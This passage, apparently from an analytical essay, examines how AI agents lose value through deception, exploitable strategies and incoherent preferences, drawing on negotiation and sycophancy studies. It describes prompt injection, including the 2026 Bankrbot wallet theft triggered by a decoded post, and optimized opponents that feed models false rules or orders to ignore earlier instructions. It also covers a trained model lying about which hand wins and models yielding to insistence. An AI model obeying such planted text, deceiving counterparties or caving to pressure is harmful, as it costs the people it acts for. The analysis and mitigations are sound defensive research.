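The fifth route is to change the agent's goals. The agents that Shapira and colleagues studied kept their operating instructions in files that they could rewrite during a conversation. If such a file came to include a lasting preference for one supplier, the agent would pay £55 and get what it now wants. It would have lost nothing according to its new utility function, which is why the formula uses the old one. But if the old preferences had a gap, as Nora's did before she met the hypnotist, they may not show a loss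 either.

### The disputed border with honest persuasion

Philosophers disagree about what such tactics have in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most of their answers into three groups, and familiar cases pose problems for each.

Three definitions of manipulation each face a counterexample. The first says that manipulation bypasses reason, as subliminal advertising would if it worked the way people imagine, but someone who gives in to a guilt trip has usually thought about it. Some philosophers therefore define manipulation as hidden influence, but a teenager who nags his parents for a phone hides nothing. Others count any influence that isn't rational, which would include dressing up for a job interview.

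A second view treats manipulation as trickery. The manipulator gives someone a false belief, a misplaced fear or excessive guilt, as Iago does to Othello. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this the most influential account but argues that it fails. Nagging and peer pressure are again hard to classify, here as trickery, because they can work without causing any mistake.

The third view treats manipulation as a kind of pressure that falls between persuasion and coercion. For example, a patient might take a drug because his doctor would be upset if he refused. Few philosophers think all manipulation is like this. In 1978 Joel Rudinow combined the last two views and defined manipulation as deception or playing on a supposed weakness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that such a definition covers more cases but doesn't explain why we use one word for two such different things.

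Separating the two halves of Rudinow's definition is still useful for preventing losses. An agent can protect itself from trickery by checking what it hears, but checking prices won't help an agent that knows the right price and gives in to avoid a quarrel.

It is harder to say when a true statement is manipulative. Patients seem more likely to choose an operation if the surgeon says that 90% survive it than if he says that 10% die. Both statements are true, and he has to start with one. Philosophers disagree about whether he manipulates a patient by choosing the one that will sway her. Coherence does help here, because the two statements describe the same gamble. A patient who maximizes expected utility and understands both will make the same choice either way.

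Versions of the trickery view also differ on intent. One requires the manipulator to regard the reasons he offers as bad, while another requires only that they be bad. A salesman who sincerely believes that the going price is £60 manipulates nobody on the first version, but his customer is still £15 poorer. Conversely, the patient who takes a drug to please his doctor may have lost nothing, if it was the drug he needed. So whether someone has lost value is a separate question from whether he has been wronged.

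### A coherent buyer and a lying expert

Clara buys old violins. A genuine one is worth £1,000 to her and a fake is worth nothing. Dealers ask £600, and half the violins they offer are fakes. With no other evidence, a violin has an expected value of 0.5 × £1,000 = £500, so she turns it down.

Clara then finds an expert who can always tell a fake. She knows from long experience that he usually reports what he sees, but that in one deal in ten the dealer has paid him to call the violin genuine regardless. Out of 100 violins, he will on average call all 50 genuine ones genuine, along with 5 of the 50 fakes. A violin he calls genuine therefore has a 50/55 chance, or about 91%, of being genuine. Its expected value is £909, and she buys it.

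This one is a worthless fake, and the dealer had paid the expert. With accurate information, Clara would have kept the £600 she spent, so she has lost £600.

The buyer is coherent and made no error of reasoning. She trusted the expert, so she treated the lie as evidence when she updated her beliefs by Bayes' rule. A less coherent buyer might have ignored the expert and saved £600.

Clara would still be right to trust him next time, although his occasional lies reduce what she gains by listening to him. If she follows his advice on 100 violins, she gains £400 on each of 50 and loses £600 on each of 5, for a net gain of £17,000. Without his advice, she would buy no violins and gain nothing.

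Now suppose that dealers have started to pay him every time, and Clara doesn't know. He calls all 100 violins genuine and she buys them all. She gains £400 on 50 of them and loses £600 on the other 50, so she is £10,000 worse off. If she had known, she would have given his word no weight and bought nothing. Her beliefs are as coherent as before, but her belief about how often he lies is now false. She will correct it if she finds out about the fakes, but hearing from him more often won't help her if she doesn't.

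Her knowledge of the source matters more than how honest he is. If she knew that dealers paid him in half of all deals, he would call 75 violins genuine, 50 of them correctly. She would buy all 75 and come out £5,000 ahead. His advice stops being worth following only when dealers pay him in more than two out of three deals.

*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies sources of this kind. In its main example, a central bank publishes a report that a political leader has influenced with some known probability, and a firm decides how much to invest without knowing whether she influenced it. Even if the probability of influence is zero, the leader has a good deal of power because she can decide in advance what the bank's reports will reveal.

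### A judge who knows that the evidence is slanted

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates that power with a prosecutor and a judge. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and she minds both kinds of mistake equally. The prosecutor always wants a conviction. He chooses which investigation to run, and the judge knows his choice. The law requires him to report the result truthfully.

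If the prosecutor presents nothing, the judge acquits everyone, because each defendant is probably innocent. If he runs an investigation that always finds the truth, she convicts only the 30% who are guilty. He does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and also 3/7 of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent, and it clears the other 40.

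| Investigation | Guilty convicted | Innocent convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| The prosecutor's choice | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| One that always finds the truth | 30 | 0 | 100 |

An incriminated defendant is guilty with probability exactly one half, so the judge is indifferent between convicting and acquitting. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts. (The prosecutor could make sure of it by incriminating very slightly fewer innocent people.) She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get as many convictions as possible.

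Bayes' rule limits what the prosecutor can do. Evidence can raise or lower the judge's belief in a defendant's guilt, but her possible beliefs afterwards must average to her initial belief. Here she ends up certain of innocence 40% of the time and 50% sure of guilt the rest of the time, and 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The prosecutor gets the most convictions by raising her belief only as far as she needs to convict. If she convicts at a probability of *t* or more, with *t* above 0.3, he can get a conviction rate of 0.3/*t*. A judge who required a 90% probability of guilt would convict only a third of defendants.

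The judge decides 70 out of 100 cases correctly with or without the prosecutor's evidence. Without it she acquits 30 guilty people, and with it she convicts 30 innocent people instead. Both results fall equally short of what she would achieve with full information, so the prosecutor has steered her without making her worse off, though the 30 innocent people she convicts are worse off.

An investigation that the judge understands cannot leave her worse off on average. She can always ignore the result and acquit, and she convicts only when the result makes guilt at least as likely as innocence. Her verdicts are therefore at least as accurate on average as they would have been without it. This argument works only if her probabilities are right, so she has to know how the prosecutor produced the evidence.

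Suppose she thinks the investigation incriminates one innocent person in ten, when in fact it incriminates everyone. She gives each defendant a 30/37 (81%) probability of being guilty and convicts all 100. She is right only 30 times and would have done much better with no evidence. Clara was in the same position after the dealers began to pay the expert every time.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also compare their model with others in which the sender may lie or stay silent, and show that the sender never gains more in those models than in theirs. For instance, if the prosecutor could say whatever he liked, a judge who knew that he always wanted a conviction would ignore him and acquit everyone. A sender benefits from lying only if the listener overestimates the sender's honesty.

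This result doesn't cover social pressure, because Kamenica and Gentzkow don't allow the sender to change the receiver's payoffs. A prosecutor who threatened to ruin the judge's career would give her a reason to convict unrelated to the defendant's guilt, and she could end up worse off without being mistaken about anything.

### How often language models give way

In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models adopt an answer just because a user insists on it. They put 200 questions to eight current models with their reasoning switched off. After the model's first reply, a scripted user proposed a particular answer in each of the next three turns. If the question had a correct answer, the user always proposed a wrong one. The user either just repeated the proposed answer or added one of twelve kinds of framing, such as an appeal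 to authority or a show of despair. Two other language models graded the replies. In a check of 120 replies on which these graders agreed, their grade matched the majority of three human annotators on 118.

| Type of question | Model endorsed the user's answer at the end |
|---|---|
| Checkable facts | 1.3% |
| Logic puzzles where one clue rules out the user's answer | 6.4% |
| Quantities nobody can know | 8.0% |
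| Contested policies | 13.1% |
| Logic puzzles where ruling it out takes 4 to 16 clues | 29.7% |
| Personal choices | 77.0% |

These figures exclude conversations in which the model already endorsed the user's answer in its first reply. The wording of the pressure made little difference. Plain repetition succeeded 15.0% of the time across all questions, slightly more often than fallacies or emotional appeals. When a model gave way, it was usually after the first attempt.

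For the harder puzzles, Yang and colleagues checked whether the model could solve each one when it first answered. Models conceded in 3.5% of conversations about puzzles they reliably solved and in 35.5% of those about puzzles they couldn't solve. Most concessions therefore reduced accuracy little, because the models had no correct answer to abandon. But the user still chose which wrong answer the model ended with, which would be useful to a dishonest seller.

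Two of the models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, also took the test at maximum reasoning. They solved nearly all the harder puzzles and never adopted the user's answer on any of them. Without reasoning, they had adopted it 19.2% and 12.5% of the time, respectively. (The researchers left out some of the largest problems because Claude ran out of space on them.) This suggests that the models had mostly followed the user because they had no answer of their own. Reasoning made less difference for personal choices, where there was nothing to check. GPT-5.6 Luna still endorsed about 90% of them.

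In this experiment, when a question had a correct answer, listening to the user could only do harm. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) also measured what a model gains by listening. GPT-4o, an older model, first chose a diagnosis or treatment in 308 multiple-choice medical cases and got 216 right. A physician then told it that it was wrong and proposed another answer, sometimes with a claim of professional authority, an explanation, or both. Explanations for correct answers came from the dataset. For wrong answers, the researchers used explanations that GPT-4o had written earlier, after they told it that the wrong answer was right.

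| What the physician added | Correct decisions turned wrong | Wrong decisions corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.2% | 19.6% |
| Authority | 3.8% | 28.3% |
| An explanation | 31.2% | 93.5% |
| Authority and an explanation | 38.7% | 97.8% |

An honest physician who explained the right answer whenever GPT-4o was wrong would have raised its score from 216 to about 302. A dishonest one who argued for a wrong answer whenever it was right would have lowered it to about 149. A model that ignored such explanations would avoid the loss but also miss the gain. GPT-4o followed the valid explanations three times as often as the fabricated ones, so it could probably tell them apart to some extent. The comparison is rough, though, because it received valid explanations only in cases it had got wrong, where it may have been less confident.

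Unsupported claims about a source's reliability also swayed the models. In another test, the prompt stated that the physician had been right in all of the last nine cases and the model wrong in all nine. This raised the share of correct decisions that the models changed to wrong ones from 3.1% to 12.0% for GPT-4o, and from 1.6% to 11.1% for the much newer Claude Sonnet 5. The models also corrected far more of their errors. Deferring to the physician would have been sensible if the record had been true, but the models had no evidence for it beyond the prompt's statement.

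An unsupported claim could also protect a correct answer. When three physicians unanimously backed a wrong answer, GPT-4o abandoned 22.0% of its correct decisions. It abandoned only 0.7% when the prompt added a claim that the current clinical guideline supported its original decision, although the prompt did not include the guideline itself.

Such rates vary a lot between studies, so no single percentage describes how persuadable a model is. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) reports that GPT-4o kept its correct stance in 27.32% of cases after three rounds of misleading persuasion on difficult exam questions. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that false claims by users reversed between 13% and 27.5% of initially correct judgments, depending on the model. Asking "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of answers. These results are compatible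 with the 1.3% that Yang and colleagues found for checkable facts, since a model can recall a fact more easily than it can refute an argument about a hard question.

### Instructions and data in one stream of text

An employee can usually distinguish her manager's orders from sentences in a supplier's brochure because they reach her in different ways. A language model receives its principal's instructions and any documents as a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and it predicts what comes next from the whole sequence. Developers train it to respond to text that reads like a request. If a document contains such text, nothing built into an ordinary model stops it from treating that text as a request from its principal.

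*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with databases, which have also run data as commands. A database handles the two differently, so a programmer can ensure that it never runs a stored value as a command. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) compares LLMs to the telephone network, which once had a similar weakness. Control signals and callers' voices travelled on the same channel until the phone companies moved the signals to a separate one in the 1980s. Callers could then no longer operate the switch by making sounds.

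Language models have no separate channel of this kind. Developers can label a passage as untrusted or put markers around it, but the labels are more text for the model to interpret. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such labels as useful but not a hard security boundary. It describes the aim as a model that can learn from a document without the document changing its goals or permissions.

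In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) tried to build the distinction between instructions and data into the model itself. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers. Their method applies a fixed rotation to these numbers for every data token, so the same word is represented differently in an instruction and in a document. In tests, models trained this way kept instructions and data apart much better and resisted prompt injection better, without performing worse in general. The method makes a successful injection less likely, but it doesn't guarantee the separation the way a database can.

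David C doubts that anyone will ever fully solve the problem for language models and recommends limiting the damage instead. He cites a simple rule that a model reading text from an outside party should have no more privileges than that party. Under this rule, a purchasing agent that had just read a supplier's price list could compare offers but could not spend the firm's money until someone at the firm approved the order.

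Even a perfect separation of instructions from data would not prevent manipulation through false beliefs or pressure. An agent that never follows instructions planted in a price list may still believe the prices in it, and if they are false it will overpay, just as the human buyer did.

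## Telling the three apart when they occur together

A single loss can have several possible causes. Suppose a firm's AI agent pays £55 for the £40 machine part after a long exchange with a salesman. He may have lied about the going price, or noticed that the agent always gives in at the fifth message. Reading the transcript won't show why the agent overpaid, because even if the salesman lied, the agent might have paid £55 without the lie. The firm can learn more by replaying the negotiation with one thing changed.

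### Changing one thing at a time

Three changes match the three kinds of loss:

- Tell the agent the truth about the goods, the rules and who wrote the instructions it has read. If the loss disappears, a false belief caused it.
- Give the agent a strategy that does as well as possible against an opponent who knows it, which in some games means an unpredictable one. If the loss disappears, the old strategy was exploitable.
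- Replace the agent's preferences with one complete ranking. If the loss disappears, the preferences were at fault.

Each change needs a limit, or it would prevent every kind of loss. The truth given to the agent can't include the opponent's next move, because the rock player would win every round if she knew it. In a card game, it can't include the opponent's hidden cards either. Liar's Poker players know that the rules allow bluffing, so whatever Solly lost to bluffs in the test by Dewey and colleagues counts as exploitability, not deception.

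The new strategy must not make the agent turn down something it prefers. Otherwise, a rule of never trading would stop the diner's losses even though the diner's preferences would still be cyclic. The new ranking should keep every preference that isn't part of a conflict, because removing a buyer's desire for the part would also stop the buyer from overpaying for it.

### One weakness each

The rock player, the diner and the buyer each met one counterparty. Suppose each now meets all three counterparties and has only the weakness already described. The rock player ranks pizzas consistently and checks prices. The diner rolls a die to choose his moves and checks prices. The buyer rolls a die to choose his moves and ranks pizzas consistently, but he believes what salesmen tell him.

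| | Fifty rounds of rock-paper-scissors | Swaps with the waiter | Buying the part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock player | loses £50 | no loss | no loss |
| Diner | no loss on average | loses 1p | no loss |
| Buyer | no loss on average | no loss | loses £15 |

Each agent loses to one counterparty and is safe from the other two, so none of the weaknesses implies another. Each of the three repairs also removes only one of these losses.

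More than one change can prevent the same loss. Nora, who lost her holiday breakfast because of a gap in her preferences, could have kept it by completing her ranking. She could also have kept it by following Thornley's rule, which changes her strategy without ever making her refuse something she prefers.

Sometimes no single change prevents the loss. Suppose the salesman's price list contains both a false market price and a planted instruction to pay £55, and either would be enough to make the agent pay. If the firm corrects only one, it still loses £15. It would have to try all combinations of the three changes, which makes eight versions of the negotiation, including the original.

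Detecting pressure requires another comparison, because an agent that gives in to a begging seller may not believe anything false. We can compare how the agent acts with and without the seller's messages, keeping his offers the same. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) describes a bargaining game that would make this easy, because it records formal offers separately from free-text messages.

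*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that an untrained buyer scored −0.017 against a seller who begged, −0.158 against one who insulted it and −0.369 against one who refused nearly every offer. After the buyer was trained on negotiation outcomes, its scores rose to 0.695, 0.499 and 0.117. Training helped, but these results don't show how much the begging itself had lowered the buyer's score. Measuring that would require a comparison in which the same buyer faces the same offers without the begging.

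### An opponent optimized for profit

Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026), in *Profit is the Red Team*, looked for the most profitable way to bargain with a given language model. They always used GPT-5.2 as the opponent. A program wrote variations of GPT-5.2's prompt, tried each one several times against the target model, and kept those that earned the most. Nobody suggested tactics or labelled any as deceptive.

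In the main game, two players have up to ten turns to divide 100 units. Each has a cost of 30, so a player who gets 50 units makes a surplus of 20. If they don't agree, both make zero. Any deal gives them a combined surplus of 40, so an opponent who makes more than 40 has persuaded the target to accept a loss it could have avoided by refusing.

| Target | Opponent's surplus before optimization | Opponent's surplus after | Target's surplus after |
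|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.50 | 65.00 | −25.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.00 | 64.45 | −24.45 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.50 | 57.85 | −17.85 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.00 | 55.25 | −15.25 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.25 | 42.40 | −2.40 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.25 | 39.10 | −13.10 |

These are averages over 20 games. GPT-OSS-120B seems to have accepted 5 units out of 100 every time. GPT-5.2's surplus and its opponent's add up to only 26. If both figures come from the same games, the players made a deal in about 13 of the 20, and in those 13 the opponent gained about 60 per game while GPT-5.2 lost about 20. In that case, GPT-5.2's average looks milder because it includes refusals as well as very bad deals.

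The 95% interval for the opponent's surplus against GPT-5.2, from about 25 to 53, is as wide as such a mixture would produce. (The paper's caption assigns its intervals to the increase in surplus. But the increase here was only 18.85, and for all six models the interval is centred on the surplus after optimization.)

Wang and colleagues call this exploitability, and the method resembles the search for a best response to a fixed strategy. But many of the tactics were false claims about the rules or scoring. In one message, the opponent claimed that a player's surplus was 100 minus its share, so an offer of 25 units was worth 75. In another, it claimed the display had swapped the two players' shares. It also posed as an official running the test and announced a default split.

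Wang and colleagues sorted the messages from this game into six groups, four of which relied on claims like these. Messages in the fifth group offered the target a menu of splits, the best of which would just have covered its cost, and those in the sixth proposed an even split. Wang and colleagues describe the tactics as mostly negotiation rather than prompt injection, though several of their examples include an order for the target to ignore its earlier instructions.

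The targets already had the true rules in their prompts, so telling them the truth would mean giving them a reason to trust those rules over the opponent's version. Each target summarized its worst games as a short list of rules, which the researchers added to its prompt. The targets' average surpluses against the same opponent then rose to between 1.55 and 9.30. This suggests that false beliefs caused much of the loss, but the lists may also have changed the targets' strategies, since such lists can contain bargaining advice as well as facts.

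A complete ranking would probably not have helped, since a larger surplus is always better in this game and the prompt told the targets to maximize theirs. A model might instead prefer to obey anyone who sounds official. Accepting 5 units would then be no loss by the model's own preferences, but its principal would lose 25.

The same search also found tactics that don't require lying. In another game, a buyer who values a day's use of a graphics processor at 80 bargains with a seller whose cost is 40. With GPT-5.2 as the seller, the buyer's average surplus rose from 17.85 to 36.75, which left the seller only about 3 of the 40 available if every game ended in a deal. Some of the buyer's messages invented official price limits, but others just kept asking for the seller's lowest price. A seller who answers honestly reveals its limit. Knowing more facts wouldn't prevent this, so the seller would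 need to bargain differently.

### A small model that learned to take the coins

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) introduced the game Trust-and-Split. In each of ten rounds, two players divide 10 coins. Each privately holds rock, paper or scissors, and the player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, while the other values it at 1. They exchange messages, and then each asks for a number of coins. If their requests total more than 10, they share the coins in proportion to their requests. Both see the hands and the requests before the next round.

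If the coins always go to the winning hand, each player averages 50 a round. If both always ask for everything, they get five coins each, worth 50 to one player and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5.

The researchers trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, to earn as much as possible against a fixed copy of the much larger GPT-OSS-120B. After about 50 training steps, it began to profit at the larger model's expense. Sometimes it misstated which hand wins. For example, when it held scissors against rock, it claimed that scissors beat rock and that the coins were therefore worth more to it. GPT-OSS-120B, which was set to reason only briefly, used its reasoning for arithmetic and accepted the claim.

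A reminder that rock beats scissors would presumably have stopped this trick, but it might not have prevented the whole loss. Piche and colleagues also trained greedy agents against copies of themselves. These agents reported their hands honestly and then asked for all the coins. Against agents trained to cooperate, the greedy agents averaged 50.6, while the cooperators averaged 17.5.

In a companion game, the players can't lie, because they can't send messages and both know what everything is worth to each of them. A player who always cooperated earned 68.3 against one who always asked for everything, but would have earned 82.5 by also asking for everything. The difference of 14.2 is a loss from strategy alone. To measure how much GPT-OSS-120B lost to lies, one could keep the small model's requests for coins and correct the false statements in its messages.

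Unpredictability isn't the remedy here. Piche and colleagues used a training method that takes the other player's rewards into account, and it usually produced agents that share with players who share and ask for more when the other player is greedy. In the game without messages, such an agent earned 82.0 against a player who always asked for everything. In Trust-and-Split, a new agent trained to profit from one of these agents learned to cooperate with it. An opponent can know this strategy exactly, and his best response is still to share. (Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play instead.)

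Whether the cooperators' low score was a loss also depends on whose goal we use to judge it. Their training had rewarded them for the two players' combined earnings, so by that standard they were right to give the coins to whoever valued them most, however little they kept. A principal who wanted coins for itself would do better with an agent that ranked outcomes by how many coins the agent received. But that would not show that the cooperators' preferences had been incoherent, because their goal was already complete and consistent.

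### Misled by a pattern

A player can also give an opponent a false belief without saying anything false. Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, give the example of a pool shark, who plays badly until someone agrees to play for money. They study opponents who expect a player's future moves to resemble her past ones.

In one game, a player chooses heads or tails and her opponent tries to guess which. He wins 1 if he is right and loses 1 if he is wrong, or he can sit out and receive a tiny payment. Each round, he picks the option that would have done best against all her past moves. She alternates between heads and tails. Whenever she has played one side more often, he guesses that side and she plays the other. When she has played both equally often, he sits out. She therefore wins about every other round. If she had to announce fixed odds and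 keep to them, she could not expect to win anything.

Ahmadi and colleagues call the difference a "deception bonus". They treat random play as unpredictability, not deception, so a player who follows announced odds isn't deceiving anyone. Here the opponent does have a false belief, because he thinks her moves are random draws when she is alternating. But correcting that belief won't help him if he keeps guessing by the same rule, and telling him that she alternates would give away her next move. Although she profits from his mistake, the remedy is a new strategy, such as guessing by coin toss, which would let him break even on average.

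The language models in *When Agents Lie* (2026) seem to have had a mistaken belief of a more ordinary kind. Three models played six well-known games, making a private plan and then a public announcement before each move. Some models treated announcements as binding and others as talk without consequences. This led to unequal payoffs from the first round, and the gap did not close over ten rounds. Telling every model whether announcements are binding would test this explanation, but the paper leaves that for future work.

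### Anchors, option order and small overcharges

An anchor is a number that pulls later offers towards it, such as a seller's high opening price. It can affect a buying agent in three ways. The agent may take the number as evidence about the market, in which case telling it the true market price would correct the error. It may keep the same view of the market and the same maximum price but concede too fast, which is a fault in its strategy. Or the anchor may change how much the agent values what it is buying.

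A firm could check for manipulation by asking the agent for the most it would pay before and after the seller speaks. Suppose the agent will pay up to £55 for a part after hearing "£60" but will sell the same part for £45 after hearing "£30". A trader could sell it the part for £55 and buy it back for £45, making a profit of £10. This couldn't happen if the agent kept one fixed value for the part.

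Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, varied what the two sides of a negotiation knew. Five language models bargained over groceries, each playing both buyer and seller. The surplus is the gap between the buyer's limit, the most it would pay, and the seller's limit, the least it would accept. When both sides knew both limits, each took between 43% and 56% of the surplus. The seller took 28% to 42% when only it knew both limits, and the buyer took 32% to 37% when only it did. The informed side did worse when the other side knew less, apparently because it gave way to the other side's extreme opening offer.

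This result is the opposite of what bargaining theory predicts, and it is uncertain because one sentence in the paper's methods swaps the labels of the two one-sided conditions. If that sentence is correct, the result agrees with the theory. However, the paper's example and honesty ratings fit the unexpected result.

Those ratings also show why it is hard to tell from a transcript what caused a loss. GPT-5.2, which was also one of the five bargaining models, rated the informed side as misleading, at about 1 on a scale from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (full helpfulness). It rated the uninformed side as slightly too trusting, yet that side got the better deal.

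In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) likewise found that models accurately represented what the other side wanted, but opening offers largely determined the final agreements. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained a small model to sell for profit. In one version, its average price was higher than the buyer's limit. The buyer knew that limit, so a false belief about the seller's costs can't fully explain why it bought.

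On a smaller scale, the order of options can also cost a model money without any false statement, through the position bias that Buchanan and Foster measured. Ranking the options without regard to position would remove the bias. If the model values the options equally, a coin toss would also work, because a seller would gain nothing by listing his product in the favoured place. But if the bias outweighs a real difference in value, a coin toss only halves the loss.

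Repeated small overcharges can look like a money pump without being one. Suppose a firm's agent checks only invoices over £100, and a supplier sends it a hundred invoices for £99, each £5 too high. The firm loses £500 by overpaying for goods it wanted, not by making a series of trades that brings it back to where it started with less money.

Telling the agent the right price for every invoice would end the loss, but somebody would have to look up a hundred prices. Random checks take less work. If a supplier who is caught has to refund the £5 and pay a £45 penalty, and the agent checks one invoice in ten, the supplier's expected gain from an overcharge is 0.9 × £5 − 0.1 × £45 = 0. Checking more than one in ten makes overcharging unprofitable. Neither fix changes the agent's preferences, which did not cause the loss.

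The forum post *Real-world examples of money-pumping?* discusses several cases that resemble money pumps but don't qualify, including bank overdraft fees and the exploitation of addiction. These look like swindles or personal failings, whereas the victim of a real money pump would presumably enjoy every trade.

Economists also use "money pump" more loosely. *Money Pumps in the Market* (Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2008) studies people who buy a lottery ticket if one earlier buyer had a good experience with it. Suppose a ticket costs £8 and pays £10 half the time. Half of these people will meet a winner and buy a ticket, and they will lose £3 on average. Their preferences may be consistent, but they have misjudged the odds, and telling them the odds would be enough to prevent the loss.

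### The objection that all three are one

A game theorist might reply that the distinction is unnecessary, because a credulous agent or one with cyclic preferences just has an exploitable strategy. A game can include private information, messages and trades, and a strategy is a rule for responding to all of them. "Believe the salesman" and "swap whenever you prefer the other slice" are both such rules, and the best responses to them are to lie and to run the money pump, respectively.

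The argument works well for credulity. Suppose the shop across the road charges either £40 or £60 for the part, with equal probability, and only the salesman knows which. He tells the buyer one of the two prices, truthfully or not, and offers the part for £5 less than that. He has no stock and has to buy the part from the other shop, so he gains exactly what the buyer loses.

A buyer who always believes him saves £5 if he is honest. But his best response is to name £60 every time. She then always pays £55, which loses her £15 when the real price is £40 and saves her £5 when it is £60, so she loses £5 on average. She could have avoided any loss by crossing the road herself, and no strategy guarantees her a gain, so the value of the game is zero and her exploitability is £5.

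This view has practical advantages. Because Wang and colleagues measured only profit, a single search could find lies, planted orders and hard bargaining, including tactics nobody had thought of. A buyer who is safe against every strategy in this game is also safe from lies.

But knowing the £5 figure isn't enough to choose a remedy. Someone who always plays rock for £5 a round also has an exploitability of £5, and checking prices won't help her. If the buyer changes only her strategy and always crosses the road, she stops losing to liars but gives up the £5 she could save with an honest salesman.

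If she looks up the price first, she can choose to buy from him only when the shop charges £60. She then saves at least £2.50 on average, whatever he claims. No strategy in the original game could guarantee this, because looking up the price gives her information she didn't have in that game. Replacing an agent's preferences also creates a new game, since it changes the payoffs, whereas changing its strategy does not.

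Cyclic preferences fit the single framework less well. Much of game theory assumes that each player has a utility function, as *Nash equilibria of games when players' preferences are quasi-transitive* (Basu and Pattanaik, 2018) points out. The diner has none, so the formula for exploitability has no payoffs to work with. Measuring losses in money instead would also count the price of a trip to Paris as a loss to a traveller who wanted to go.

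Some of game theory works without utility functions. *Noncooperative games and nontransitive preferences* (1986) proves that Nash equilibria exist under a weaker theory of preference that allows cycles. In that theory, a player can randomize to hide a move from the opponent, or to choose among options that the player ranks in a cycle.

Suppose the diner's three preferences are equally strong, and compare a slice chosen by rolling a die with a slice of onion. The roll is equally likely to give him onion, pineapple (which he likes less than onion) or mushroom (which he likes more). The possible gain and loss cancel out, as they do in rock-paper-scissors, and the same holds when the roll is compared with either of the other two slices, so he is content to roll. But rolling doesn't protect him from the waiter. If he gets mushroom, he will still pay a penny to have pineapple instead.

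*Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games* (Nau and McCardle, 1990) unifies the subject from the other direction, by extending Dutch books to games. It treats a player's choice of move as a bet. Someone who chooses rock over paper accepts a bet that pays rock's payoff minus paper's, which is −1 if the opponent plays rock or paper and +2 if he plays scissors. An outside observer combines such bets from all the players and tries to make money without risk.

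Nau and McCardle prove that the observer cannot do this to the players' actual moves if and only if those moves have positive probability in some correlated equilibrium, a kind of equilibrium in which the players may coordinate through a shared signal. *Joint Coherence in Games of Incomplete Information* extends the approach to games with private information.

Their standard rules out strictly dominated strategies, but the rock player meets it even while losing £50 to an opponent who keeps playing paper. In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, rock is played against paper one time in nine, so the observer can't make a riskless profit from that outcome.

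## What AI agents have lost value to so far

In May 2026, thieves took cryptocurrency from wallets managed by an AI trading bot. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has also let an agent run a shop with real money as a test. Most of the other evidence comes from tests and simulations. A simulation shows what an agent does under conditions a researcher chose, but it can't show how often those conditions arise or whether anyone would exploit them.

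### Two thefts from Bankr wallets

Bankr's bot, Bankrbot, trades cryptocurrency for people on instructions in ordinary language, for instance in a post on the social network X. Bankr creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including the account of Grok, xAI's chatbot. On 4 May 2026 Bankrbot sent 3 billion DRB tokens from Grok's wallet to a stranger. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* values them at $155,000 to $200,000.

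The stranger had reportedly posted a disguised message on X. Grok replied with a readable version, which told Bankrbot to send the tokens, and Bankrbot treated this public reply as an order from the wallet's owner. Grok may have only decoded a text for someone. The loss came from Bankrbot's mistake about who was giving the order, so it counts as manipulation by prompt injection. An earlier version of Bankrbot ignored Grok's replies to prevent this kind of attack, but Bankr's developer said the latest rewrite had left that protection out.

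According to the developer, whoever controls Grok's X account also controls the wallet, so xAI presumably bore the loss. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* also lists holders of DRB among the victims. This may be because the stranger reportedly sold the tokens soon afterwards, and a large sale can push down the price. The developer said 80% of the funds had come back. If that share refers to the tokens' value on the day, the remaining loss was $31,000 to $40,000.

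CryptoSlate treats the theft mainly as a failure of controls around the models. Ordinary software that enforced a spending limit or a list of approved recipients could have blocked the payment even after Bankrbot had accepted the order. David C's rule, that a model reading an outsider's text should have no more privileges than the outsider, would have had the same effect.

On 19 May Bankr announced that an attacker had got into 14 of its wallets, and promised to repay any losses. The Merkle, a cryptocurrency news site, estimates the losses at $170,000 or more. The dates and the number of wallets show that the two reports describe separate thefts, although the amounts are similar.

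The cause of the later theft is uncertain. The Merkle describes much the same trick as on 4 May, but it seems to have mixed in details of the earlier theft. Its source for the cause is Yu Xian, a founder of the security firm SlowMist, who was quoting a reply from Bankrbot. A bot's explanation of its own failure is weak evidence. Bankr's developer had also said after the first theft that Bankr now blocked Grok's account more strictly, so if the bot's explanation is right, that block failed within about two weeks. Otherwise the attacker may have broken into the wallets, and the theft would not be evidence about how AI agents make decisions.

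### A shop that lost money

In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI agents, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, nearly all of them employees, over Slack. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to less than $800.

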